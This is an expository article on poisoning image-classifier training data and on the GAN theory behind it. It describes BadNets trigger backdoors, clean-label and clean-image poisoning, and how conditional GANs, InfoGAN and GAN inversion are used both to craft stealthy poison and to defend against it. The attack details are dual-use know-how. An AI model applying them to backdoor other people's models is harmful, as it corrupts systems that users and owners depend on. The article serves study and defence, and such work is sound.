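# Conditional GANs, InfoGANs and GAN inversion in the poisoning of image data

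## Data poisoning and how a GAN is trained

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes part of a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to make artificial images and the other to tell them from real ones. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used GANs in attacks, to make poisoned training images or choose which labels to falsify, and in defenses, to recover hidden triggers, rebuild missing clean data and clean suspect images.

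Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, and it learns to do so from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. If some of the labels are false, or some of the images carry an odd mark, training fits the network to those too.

### Who can reach the training data

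Many people can poison training data, mostly because modern datasets are too large for one organisation to make by hand. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two routes. An outsider can passively put corrupted material on the web and wait for a scraper to collect it, or actively send samples to whoever assembles the data, such as the operator of a spam filter. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own local data, exposes even more, since each participant controls both the inputs and the labels on their device. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds open-source datasets and third-party data vendors to the list of entry points. A hired annotator controls only the labels, not the images, but that is enough for some attacks.

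The poisoner need not be a criminal. Goldblum and colleagues discuss Fawkes, a tool that alters people's photos before they post them, so that a facial recognition system cannot match the altered photos to clean ones. (Later work found it ineffective against real-world systems.)

The share of the data an attacker controls varies widely between papers. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, put the usual ceiling at under 30% of the samples, though a backdoor can need far less.

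### Three aims, and the BadNets example

The March 2025 edition of the official attack vocabulary from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies poisoning attacks by what they damage (NIST, 2025). An availability attack makes the model less accurate overall. A targeted attack changes the predictions for only a few chosen test inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model predict a class the attacker picked whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

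Availability attacks are the easiest to notice, because an owner who tests the model on held-out images will find the accuracy low. A model poisoned by a targeted attack still passes that test. In one method that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker slightly alters training images of one class until their internal features resemble those of a single chosen test image, so that the trained model misclassifies that image. The attacker has to choose the test image in advance. With a backdoor, the attacker can decide after deployment which images should carry the trigger, but somebody has to get the trigger into those images as well as into the training data.

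*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the basic example of a backdoor. The attacker is a malicious trainer, to whom a user sends a network design and a dataset. The user accepts the trained network if it scores well on a validation set that the trainer never had. The trainer could tamper with any part of the training, but poisoning the data was enough to insert the backdoor.

BadNets first tests its attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, lights up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gives the copies a false label and adds them to the training set. The paper tests all 90 pairs of true and false digits. On ordinary digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the poisoned images. On digits with the trigger pixel, the network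 gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a variant that labeled every altered digit as the next one up, some filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond specifically to the trigger.

The second test used US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning), with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The attacker wanted the model to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs.

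| Network | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The average accuracies are comparable to the honest network's, as Gu and colleagues say. But the network trained with the bomb sticker was twelve points less accurate on clean speed-limit signs (middle column), which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger can work outside the dataset. The backdoor survived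 in weakened form when they retrained the network's last layers on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it.

### Mislabelled, clean-label and clean-image poison

BadNets poison is easy for a person to spot because its labels are visibly wrong, as when a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They hid 100 BadNets-style images in the training set, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to find the examples with the least plausible labels. The worst 300 included more than 20 of the 100 poisoned images, all visibly mislabeled, so a person checking them would probably notice the attack well before seeing 20.

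In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the image but the label still looks right to a person. The simplest version puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found that this barely worked. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the backdoor succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. They argue that a frog with a small square in the corner is still easy to recognise as a frog, so the model learns to rely very little on the square. A clean-label attacker therefore has to make the rest of the image harder to learn from, and one way to do this is to blend images with a GAN.

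NIST defines clean-label poisoning slightly differently, as poisoning by an attacker who does not control the labels. The two definitions usually agree, but an attacker who could change the labels and prefers to leave them plausible meets only the first.

Clean-image poisoning changes only the labels and leaves every image as it was, whereas clean-label poisoning does the reverse. Ramirez and colleagues note that random label changes lower accuracy across all classes, while changes aimed at one class make the model misclassify that class. Zhao and colleagues also list FLIP, a method that plants a backdoor through labels alone. Searching the pixels for strange marks will not reveal this kind of poisoning, but comparing the images with their labels might. "Clean" refers only to the half of a training example that looks innocent, so BadNets, which changes both the image and the label, is neither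 clean-image nor clean-label.

### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR) measure a backdoor's effect. CA is the model's accuracy on unaltered test images. ASR is the share of triggered test images from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. ASR excludes images from the target class because even a flawless model without a backdoor would assign them to that class. With ten equally common classes, including them would give such a model an ASR of 10%.

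The trigger can also lower the accuracy of a network without a backdoor. In the traffic-sign tests, the yellow square reduced such a network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% because it covered part of the sign. On a network with a backdoor meant to produce random wrong labels, accuracy with the square was 1.3%. The backdoor caused most of that drop, but covering the sign also contributed.

The poison rate is the share of the data that the attacker has poisoned. Papers divide by different totals, so their rates can be compared only when those totals are known. Turner and colleagues use two totals in the same paper. In their main experiments, 75 poisoned images are 1.5% of the 5,000 images in the target class. In the appendix, where they repeat the BadNets attack, 75 images are 0.15% of the 50,000 images in the whole training set. Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies to an intact dataset and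 state their number relative to its original size. Copies equal to 10% of the original therefore make up only about 9.1% of the enlarged set, and copies equal to 100% make up half.

### The game between generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN. The generator G takes a latent vector z, which is a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks play for the same quantity V, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

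$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over real images in the first term and over random latent vectors in the second. The first term is high when D gives real images scores near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated images scores near 0. G can affect only the second term. The shorthand for the whole game is $\min_G \max_D V$.

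One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of latent vectors and run them through G. Draw an equally large batch of real images.
2. Run both batches through D and compute V. Move D's parameters a small step in the direction that raises V. Goodfellow and colleagues allow for several such steps per round but used one, the cheapest option.
3. Draw a fresh batch of latent vectors and run them through G and then through D. With D's parameters fixed, work backwards from D's scores to find how each parameter of G affects them, and move G's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers V.

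Then the next round begins. G never receives a real image. It learns about real images only through D, which gives it a direction in which to change its output.

### The best discriminator and what it implies

Suppose that G stays fixed for a while. Its outputs follow some probability distribution, $p_g$, and the real images follow $p_{\text{data}}$. V is then a sum over all possible images:

$$V = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

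If D can take any value at any image, it can maximise the bracket separately for each x. Write a for the real density at that image, b for the generated density and y for D's answer. The bracket is $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$, and its slope is $a/y - b/(1-y)$. The slope is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$, and since the curve bends downwards everywhere, this is the maximum. So the optimal discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

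For an image where the real density is 0.3 and the generated density is 0.1, the discriminator's best output is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. With natural logarithms, the bracket is then about −0.225, which is higher than at 0.5 (−0.277) or 0.9 (−0.262). *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator as a local density ratio. The example shows why, since 0.75 to 0.25 is 3 to 1, the ratio of the two densities.

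Now put this best D back into V and ask what is left for G to minimise. Let m be the average of the two distributions, $(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)/2$. Then $D^*$ equals $p_{\text{data}}/2m$, and $1-D^*$ equals $p_g/2m$. Each logarithm sheds a constant −log 2, which makes −log 4 in total, and the remainder is

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + KL(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + KL(p_g\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,JSD(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

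KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, which is zero only if p and q are the same. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of the two KL terms. It measures how far apart the real and generated distributions are, and is zero only when they match. When the discriminator is optimal, training G therefore amounts to minimizing the JSD.

For example, suppose there are only two possible images, and the first makes up 75% of the real data but 25% of G's output. The best D then outputs 0.75 for the first image and 0.25 for the second, C(G) is about −1.125 and the divergence is about 0.131. If G matches the real proportions, the best D outputs 0.5 for both images and C(G) falls to its minimum, −log 4, or about −1.386. If G only produces images that never occur in the real data, the best D classifies every image correctly and C(G) is 0, its maximum.

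### Where real training falls short

The proof that G ends up at this equilibrium assumes unlimited capacity, a D that reaches its optimum at every step, and a G that can reshape its distribution directly. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states the condition for convergence as updates made "directly in function space". Real networks have a finite number of parameters, and adjusting those parameters in small steps can get stuck or cycle without converging. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2014, but defended the method by arguing that such networks perform very well in practice.

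Both an undertrained discriminator and a perfect one cause problems for the generator. If D falls short of its optimum, V lies below the true C(G), and G minimizes only a lower bound on the divergence, as *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out. G may lower this bound without coming any closer to the real data. Training D to completion in every round would be slow, and on a finite dataset D would overfit, fitting the peculiarities of that sample. If real and generated images do not overlap at all, a perfect D can output 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) notes that such constant outputs cause problems in practice. A flat function has no slope, so it provides no direction for updating G.

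A milder form of this happens at the start of nearly every run, when G's images are poor and D rejects them with confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a fix, now known as the non-saturating loss, in which G maximises log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Both losses reward G for a higher score from D, but their slopes differ. If D gives a generated image a probability of 0.01, the slope with respect to D's raw score, before conversion to a probability, has size 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the new one, so the push on G is 99 times as strong. The equilibrium stays the same, but the Jensen–Shannon result applies to the original loss, so it is a less exact guide to how a GAN with the new loss behaves before reaching equilibrium.

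GAN training can also lead to mode collapse, which Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario". If G trains too long while D is held fixed, it minimizes its loss by mapping almost every latent vector to the few images that D scores highest. Each image can look excellent, but together they lack most of the variety in the real data. This is a problem for a poisoner because a few hundred near-identical images in a training set are easy to spot.

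### What the game offers each side

An attacker wants poisoned images that harm the classifier but look like ordinary data. D's score is a rough measure of how detectable an image is, and because the score is differentiable, the attacker can train a generator both to harm the classifier and to score well with D. A generator can also produce poison faster. Crafting poison directly means solving one optimisation problem inside another, because the effect of each candidate image shows only after a model has trained on it. Goldblum and colleagues note that a generator that has learned to imitate such poison makes each new image in a single pass. Ramirez and colleagues cite a similar method, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), that sped up poison generation by a factor of up to 239.

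A defender can use the same score to measure how natural an image is and re-examine images that score low, but the score can be unreliable. The formula for $D^*$ compares the real data with the output of one particular generator. The proof leaves D's output undefined for images that neither would produce, and poison made by another method may well be among them. If G reaches equilibrium, D outputs 0.5 for every image. The worst case is a GAN trained on data that already contain the poison, because the poison is then part of $p_{\text{data}}$ and D learns to score it as real.

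## Conditional GANs and InfoGAN

An ordinary GAN gives the user no control over which image it generates. To get a handwritten 7 from a GAN trained on MNIST, the user has to keep drawing latent vectors until one produces a 7. Conditional GANs and InfoGANs extend the GAN with an extra input that gives the user more control. In a conditional GAN, this input is a known label, and the model learns to generate images that match it. In an InfoGAN, the input has no meaning at first, and training ties it to some feature of the images.

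### The conditional objective

Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the first extension by feeding an extra input y to both networks. (Goodfellow and colleagues had already mentioned the possibility, as *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) points out.) For MNIST, y is the digit's label, written as nine zeros and a one. The objective is the ordinary GAN's with y added to both terms:

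$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,y}[\log(1-D(G(z,y),y))]$$

In the first term, D receives a real image with its label. In the second, G receives a latent vector and a label, and D receives the resulting image with the same label. D therefore judges the image and label together, so it can learn to reject even a flawless image of a 3 labelled 7.

Mirza and Osindero's trained generator produced rows of digits, one row per label, and the digits appear to match their labels. To evaluate the model, they drew 1,000 generated digits per class, fitted a smooth probability density around them, and computed how probable the real test digits were under that density. The conditional GAN scored 132 and the ordinary GAN 225, where higher is better. This score was their only measurement, and it does not depend on whether the digits match their labels, so the sample images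 are the only evidence that the label controls the output. Mirza and Osindero offered the result as a proof of concept and expected more tuning to close the gap.

### Why the discriminator needs the label

In a conditional GAN, D must receive the label as well as G for G to learn to generate images that match it. G learns only from D's scores, and those scores cannot depend on the label if D does not receive it.

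A generator G could draw perfect digits in the right proportions while ignoring the label y. If the discriminator D receives only the images, its best output is always 0.5, so V is already at its minimum of about −1.386 and G cannot lower it by using y. If D also receives the label, and the ten digits are equally common, nine in ten of G's image-label pairs are mismatched. Such pairs never occur in the real data, so the best D gives them 0. A matching pair is ten times as common in the real data as in G's output, so the best D gives it 10/11, or about 0.91. This raises V to about −0.34, and G can reach the minimum only by making its digits match their labels.

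Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) ran this comparison on real networks in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. Their condition is an image. For example, G receives a map of a street scene in which each colour stands for a kind of object (road, car, building), and must produce a matching photograph. To measure the match, they had a separate network label every pixel of the generated photograph, and counted how often the labels agreed with the map.

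| What G was trained on | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| D sees only the photograph | 0.22 |
| D sees the photograph and the map | 0.57 |
| Pixel-by-pixel error only, no D | 0.42 |
| Pixel error, and D sees only the photograph | 0.64 |
| Pixel error, and D sees both | 0.66 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 |

In the first row, the generator had collapsed to nearly the same street scene for every map. But the fourth row qualifies the argument. The pixel error compares each output with the real photograph for that map, so it also penalizes a generator that ignores the map, and giving D the map as well adds little. D needs the condition as an input when nothing else in the training ties the output to it.

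Giving D the condition may not be enough either. *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (2024) argues that an ordinary conditional discriminator can ignore the condition and judge only the image. It proposes a remedy that needs no new data, which is to shuffle the training data so that real images are paired with the wrong conditions, and to train D to classify those pairs as fake.

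Isola and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem when they gave G random noise along with the input image, because G learned to ignore the noise. They then added randomness by switching off some of the network's units at random, but the output still varied only slightly. A poisoner who needs several hundred different images from a generator like this would need several hundred different inputs.

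### A code without a label

*Comparing Generative Adversarial Network Techniques for Image Creation and Modification* (2018) notes that a conditional GAN needs a label for every training image. The user can control only labelled attributes. MNIST has no labels for slant or stroke width, so a conditional GAN trained on it cannot be told to generate a slanted 7.

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan et al., 2016) aims to find such features without labels. It splits the generator's random input into the usual latent vector z and a short latent code c, so the generator becomes G(z,c). The code can be, for instance, one variable with ten possible values. The user draws it at random during training and can set it by hand afterwards.

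Adding c does not by itself make G use it. The real images have no codes, so D cannot check whether an image matches its code the way a conditional discriminator checks a label. G can treat c as extra noise or ignore it. Chen and colleagues therefore reward G for making images from which the code can be recovered, and they measure this with mutual information.

### Entropy and mutual information

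The entropy H of a random quantity is the average surprise at learning its value, where a value with probability p has surprise −log p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A two-valued code with equal probabilities has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats, and a ten-valued code with equal probabilities has log 10, or about 2.303 nats. A two-valued code that takes one value 90% of the time has an entropy of only about 0.325 nats, because its value is usually easy to predict.

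The mutual information between a code and an image x = G(z,c) is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code:

$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c\mid x)$$

Here H(c|x) is the average entropy of the code that remains once the image is known. If G ignores the code, the image contains no information about it and I is zero. For a discrete code, I reaches its maximum, H(c), when the code can be determined with certainty from every image.

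Computing H(c|x) exactly requires P(c|x), the probability that a given image came from each code. Finding this would mean working backwards through G to account for every latent vector that could have produced the image, which is impractical for a neural network. Chen and colleagues instead train a recognition network Q, which takes an image and outputs a probability Q(c|x) for each code. Q's outputs give a lower bound on the mutual information, which can be derived in four steps.

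1. Write the remaining entropy as an average over generated images and over the codes that could have produced each one:

$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c\mid x)}[\log P(c\mid x)]$$

2. Replace log P with log Q + log(P/Q). The second part averages to a KL divergence:

$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c\mid x)}[\log Q(c\mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[KL(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

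3. A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the right-hand side smaller:

$$I(c;G(z,c)) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid x)] + H(c)$$

4. The average still seems to require codes drawn from the unknown P(c|x). But drawing an image and then a code that could have produced it gives the same pairs, with the same frequencies, as drawing a code and then generating an image from it. The second order is easy, because it is how G works anyway.

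The gap in step 3 equals the KL term from step 2, so the bound is tight when Q gives the true probabilities P(c|x) for every image that G can produce. If the code is discrete and the bound reaches H(c), the bound must be tight, because the mutual information cannot exceed H(c). This check does not require knowing P(c|x).

### What the bound is worth in numbers

A fair two-valued code has entropy H = 0.693 nats. Suppose that for each image Q assigns 90% probability to one of the two values and is right 90% of the time, so that it is calibrated. The average of log Q is then 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325, and the bound is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If Q always assigns 50% to each value, the bound is zero. Overconfidence also lowers the bound, which falls to 0.224 nats if Q assigns 99% but is still right 90% of the time.

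The true mutual information may be higher than 0.368 even though Q is calibrated. Suppose that four in five images determine their code completely and the rest contain no information about it. If Q cannot distinguish the two kinds and always assigns 90% probability to its predicted code, its predictions are correct for all of the first kind and half of the second, which makes 90% overall. The bound is still 0.368, but the mutual information is 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.555. A better Q would assign its prediction 100% for the first kind and 50% for the second, which would raise the bound to 0.555.

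### Training an InfoGAN

With the bound written as $L_I(G,Q)$ and a weight λ, the full objective is

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I(G,Q)$$

Since H(c) is fixed, training can change only the average of log Q in the bound. Each round proceeds as in an ordinary GAN, except that Q also predicts the code behind each generated image, and the updates to Q and G both raise the probability Q assigns to the correct code. G therefore has to produce images that D classifies as real and from which Q can recover the code.

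One reviewer at NIPS (2016), which published the paper, fairly described this as training a GAN with an extra branch that predicts part of the generator's input, and thought the paper made it look more complicated. In most of the experiments, Q shares all but its last layers with D, so it adds almost no computation. For a continuous code, Q outputs a mean and a spread instead of a list of probabilities.

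Q learns to predict codes from generated images alone, because only those have known codes. Its predictions for real photographs are useful only to the extent that G's images resemble those photographs.

### What the codes captured on MNIST

Chen and colleagues first trained an InfoGAN on MNIST with a single ten-valued code. The bound quickly reached about 2.30 nats, which is H(c), so the codes could be recovered from the images almost perfectly. For comparison, they trained an ordinary GAN with the same extra input and a Q to predict that input from the images, but they did not train G to make it predictable, and the bound stayed low. A low bound could also mean a poor Q, but Chen and colleagues assume that theirs was good enough to rule this out.

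A second experiment used one ten-valued code and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. With the rest of the input held fixed, changing the ten-valued code usually changed the digit, while varying one continuous code tilted the digit from left to right and varying the other changed its width. The generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness to keep the digit looking natural, and it still drew sensible digits when the continuous codes reached −2 and 2, outside the training range. In the ordinary GAN, changing the ten-valued input had no clear effect.

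Chen and colleagues quantitatively evaluated only InfoGAN's ten-valued code. After training the model without labels, they used labels to match each of the code's values to a digit. Used as a classifier, the code got 5% of MNIST digits wrong. The evidence that other codes control tilt and width is visual.

The InfoGAN paper reported similar results on harder images. On 3D renderings of faces, the codes captured pose, elevation, lighting and face width. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, they captured features such as glasses, hairstyle and emotion. The NIPS reviewers liked the paper, but several complained that nearly all the evidence came from visual inspection of the images. One noticed that turning a face sometimes also changed the person's identity. Another pointed out that the ten-valued code relied on prior knowledge that there are ten digits.

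### Nothing names the feature

The objective only rewards G for producing images that D accepts and from which Q can recover the code. Suppose G used the ten-valued code to sort digits by slant, from far left to far right, and left the choice of digit to z. Q could recover the code just as well, the bound would again approach 2.30, and D would still accept the images, so the mutual information term does not favor digits over slants. On MNIST, the code probably captured digit identity because the digits form ten separate clusters, which a ten-valued code fits easily. This depends on the structure of MNIST and may not hold for other datasets.

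The appendix to *InfoGAN* suggests how much the outcome depends on the settings. On images of chairs, Chen and colleagues obtained a code for rotation with a weight of 10 on the continuous code, and a code for width with a weight of 0.05. For each face and chair feature, they chose to show the run out of five that most resembled earlier results from labelled data. A reviewer asked whether the codes were always interpretable or whether some runs came out muddled, which cannot be determined from the best run of five.

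An interpretable code can also depend on class. In the MNIST experiment, the code corresponded almost exactly to the digit class. An attacker who uses a feature as a backdoor trigger wants one that images of any class can have. If the code mostly separates 3s from 8s, relabelling the images with one value of it damages accuracy on a whole digit, and the owner will notice.

### Is disentanglement possible without labels?

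A representation is disentangled when each code controls one underlying factor of the images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from images alone without assumptions about both the model and the data.

The proof can be illustrated with two independent codes, one for slant and one for stroke width, that follow normal distributions with equal variance. Plotted against each other, their values form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees does not change its shape, but each new axis mixes slant and stroke width. A generator that uses the new axes produces the same images with the same frequencies, so the correct pair cannot be identified from the data. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such remixings exist for any set of two or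 more independent continuous codes. Mutual information cannot be used to choose between them, because reversible remixing leaves it unchanged.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. All were variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few random variables, so InfoGAN was not among them. They scored each model on how well its variables separated the true factors. On average, the choice among the six training objectives explained 37% of the variation in scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with bad settings and a lucky seed often beat one with good settings and an unlucky seed, and they found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings that had worked on one dataset did at least as well on another as randomly chosen settings only 59% of the time, when scored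 by the same measure. An attacker who trains a single InfoGAN and trusts the result takes a similar risk, although they did not measure that risk for GANs.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) present *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* as a challenge to this impossibility result. They prove that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and scale, under two main assumptions. The first is that changes to different factors alter the image in directions at right angles to each other, with an added technical condition on how factors interact. The second is that every combination of factor values is possible.

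In the slant-and-width example, if a step in slant changes the image more than a step in width, the mixed axes no longer move the image at right angles, and the first assumption rules them out. If the two steps change the image equally, the second assumption can rule them out, provided the codes have a limited range. The codes' values then fill a square, which becomes a diamond when turned 45 degrees. At a corner of the diamond, one code is at its extreme value and the other cannot vary.

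The experiments support the first assumption. When Simon and colleagues removed the pressure towards right angles from a variational autoencoder, one standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on simple shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D scenes. They did not test InfoGAN. Their theorem is consistent with the earlier one by Locatello and colleagues, which ruled out disentanglement only when no assumptions are made. It is less clear whether these assumptions hold for photographs. A dataset with no ships on grass, for example, lacks some combinations of object and background, so a code for green backgrounds would carry information about class.

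An observed extra variable, such as a class label, can also make the hidden factors recoverable, according to results reviewed in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026). These results require, among other things, that the factors' distribution change enough with the label. An attacker who wants a trigger unrelated to class would draw the code from the same distribution for every class, so this requirement would not be met.

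One can combine the two extensions by giving the networks both a known label y and a code c for unlabelled features. G then does not need to use c to represent class, because y already supplies it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use such a conditional InfoGAN to choose which labels to falsify in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. They acknowledge that drawing c independently of y does not guarantee that c will represent a feature unrelated to class. For example, the code could stand for one feature in 3s and another in 7s. Chen and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their images of chairs, where the same rotation code turned different types of chair in different ways.

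## GAN inversion and backdoors made by blending images in latent space

A GAN's generator G turns latent vectors into images. GAN inversion finds the latent vector z from which G best reproduces an existing image x. Editing a real photograph with a GAN usually starts with inversion, since G accepts only latent vectors as input. Turner and colleagues made clean-label poison by inverting two photographs from different classes, mixing their latent vectors and generating an image from the mixture.

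The usual objective is the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared differences over all pixels. G's parameters stay fixed and only z changes. The discriminator has no role here, so nothing in the objective rewards a natural-looking result. (Model inversion is a different task despite its name. It starts from a trained classifier and reconstructs images typical of its training data.)

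### A generator with two pixels

Suppose that images have only two pixels, the latent vector is a single number, and G(z) = (z, 2z). The range of the generator is then a straight line, on which the second pixel is always twice the first. The image x = (1.2, 1.9) lies slightly off that line. Its squared distance from G(z) is

$$(z-1.2)^2 + (2z-1.9)^2$$

The slope of this expression is 10z − 10, which is zero at z = 1. The best reconstruction is therefore (1, 2), and the residual, x minus the reconstruction, is (0.2, −0.1).

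A computer would normally find this answer by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves z a small step against the slope. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 0.05, z moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the error halves at every step.

The residual is the part of the image that the generator cannot reproduce. If the clean image was (1, 2) and an attacker added (0.2, −0.1), inversion has removed the whole perturbation. But if the original photograph was (1.2, 1.9), inversion has deleted real detail. The residual is (0.2, −0.1) in both cases, so a defender cannot tell from it alone whether inversion removed a perturbation or real detail.

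Inversion also misses any perturbation along the line. If the attacker adds (0.1, 0.2) to the clean image, the result is (1.1, 2.2), which G can produce exactly, so inversion returns it unchanged. If the attacker adds (0.3, 0.1) instead, inversion removes the part perpendicular to the line, (0.2, −0.1), and keeps the part along it, (0.1, 0.2).

### Why the search can get stuck

The two-pixel problem has a single minimum because the range is straight. The range of a real generator is curved, so the distance to a given image can have several minima. For example, with G(z) = (z, z²) and x = (0.5, 2), the squared distance has a minimum of 0.74 at z ≈ 1.30 and a worse one of 3.18 at z ≈ −1.13. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the worse minimum whenever it starts below about −0.17. The standard approach to such non-convex problems is to search from several random starting points and keep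 the best result.

The number of starts matters a lot in practice. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced each test image with its reconstruction before classifying it. On clean MNIST digits, with 100 gradient steps per start, the classifier was right 70.4% of the time with one start, 98.1% with ten and 99.7% with twenty. Because the digits were clean, the errors with one start came mostly from poor reconstructions.

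Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, prove that gradient descent reaches the best z under certain conditions. The main condition is that the slope at every point the search visits is at least some fixed multiple of the distance to the solution, which rules out flat spots and false minima along the path. With a suitable step size, the error then shrinks by a constant factor per step, as it does in the two-pixel example. Earlier proofs assumed a generator with random or nearly random weights, which a trained GAN does not have.

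The new, weaker condition is still an assumption. Thaker and colleagues conjecture that it holds in practice, partly because GAN inversion often works, and they give examples of non-random networks that appear to satisfy it. They leave a proof for particular classes of network to future work. Their theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, one of the most common.

### Search, encoder, or both

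Searching separately for every image is slow. In the tests by Samangouei and colleagues, 200 search steps took 0.54 seconds per small greyscale image from one starting point, and 0.68 seconds from ten starting points in parallel. At the second rate, inverting a training set of 50,000 images one after another would take more than nine hours. The time matters little to an attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned images, but it is a real problem for a defender who wants to clean a whole dataset or a service that must answer quickly.

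An encoder avoids the search because it is a network that maps an image to a latent vector in a single pass. In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) trained one for an existing generator and called the method InvGAN. They draw a random z, generate G(z) and train the encoder to recover z from the image, so they need no real images. Two further terms in the objective keep the reconstruction close to the generated image and make it resemble G's ordinary output. The drawback is that the encoder trains only on images that G can produce exactly, and G usually cannot produce an exact copy of a real photograph.

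The two methods can also work together, with the encoder supplying the starting point for a short search. Lin and colleagues compared all these options on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Mean squared pixel error | Fréchet inception distance | Reconstructions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 200 steps | 0.03 | 40.2 | 44% |
| Encoder only | 0.10 | 22.4 | 59% |
| Encoder, then 200 steps | 0.08 | 23.9 | 59% |

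The Fréchet inception distance measures how much the reconstructions, as a group, differ from real images in the features a standard network extracts, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a pre-trained classifier still recognised the object.

The search produced the reconstructions closest to the original pixels, but they were the hardest to recognise. Squared pixel error treats all pixels alike, so a smeared image with roughly the right colours everywhere can score better than a sharp one whose edges are slightly out of place. Adding 200 steps after the encoder brought the reconstructions a little closer to the original pixels but did not make them easier to recognise. Lin and colleagues kept those steps because they make the defence harder to attack.

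The encoder and the generator can also be trained together. Lin and colleagues argue that this harms the generator because it changes the GAN's objective. In their comparison, a classifier recognised only 35% of the reconstructions from one such method, ALI.

### Inversion as a defence at test time

Defense-GAN was designed to counter adversarial examples rather than poisoning. Adversarial examples are test images with small perturbations that make a normally trained classifier misclassify them. Samangouei and colleagues trained a GAN on clean images and reasoned that its range would contain similar images but not the perturbations. Inverting a suspect image and classifying the reconstruction should then undo the attack without any change to the classifier.

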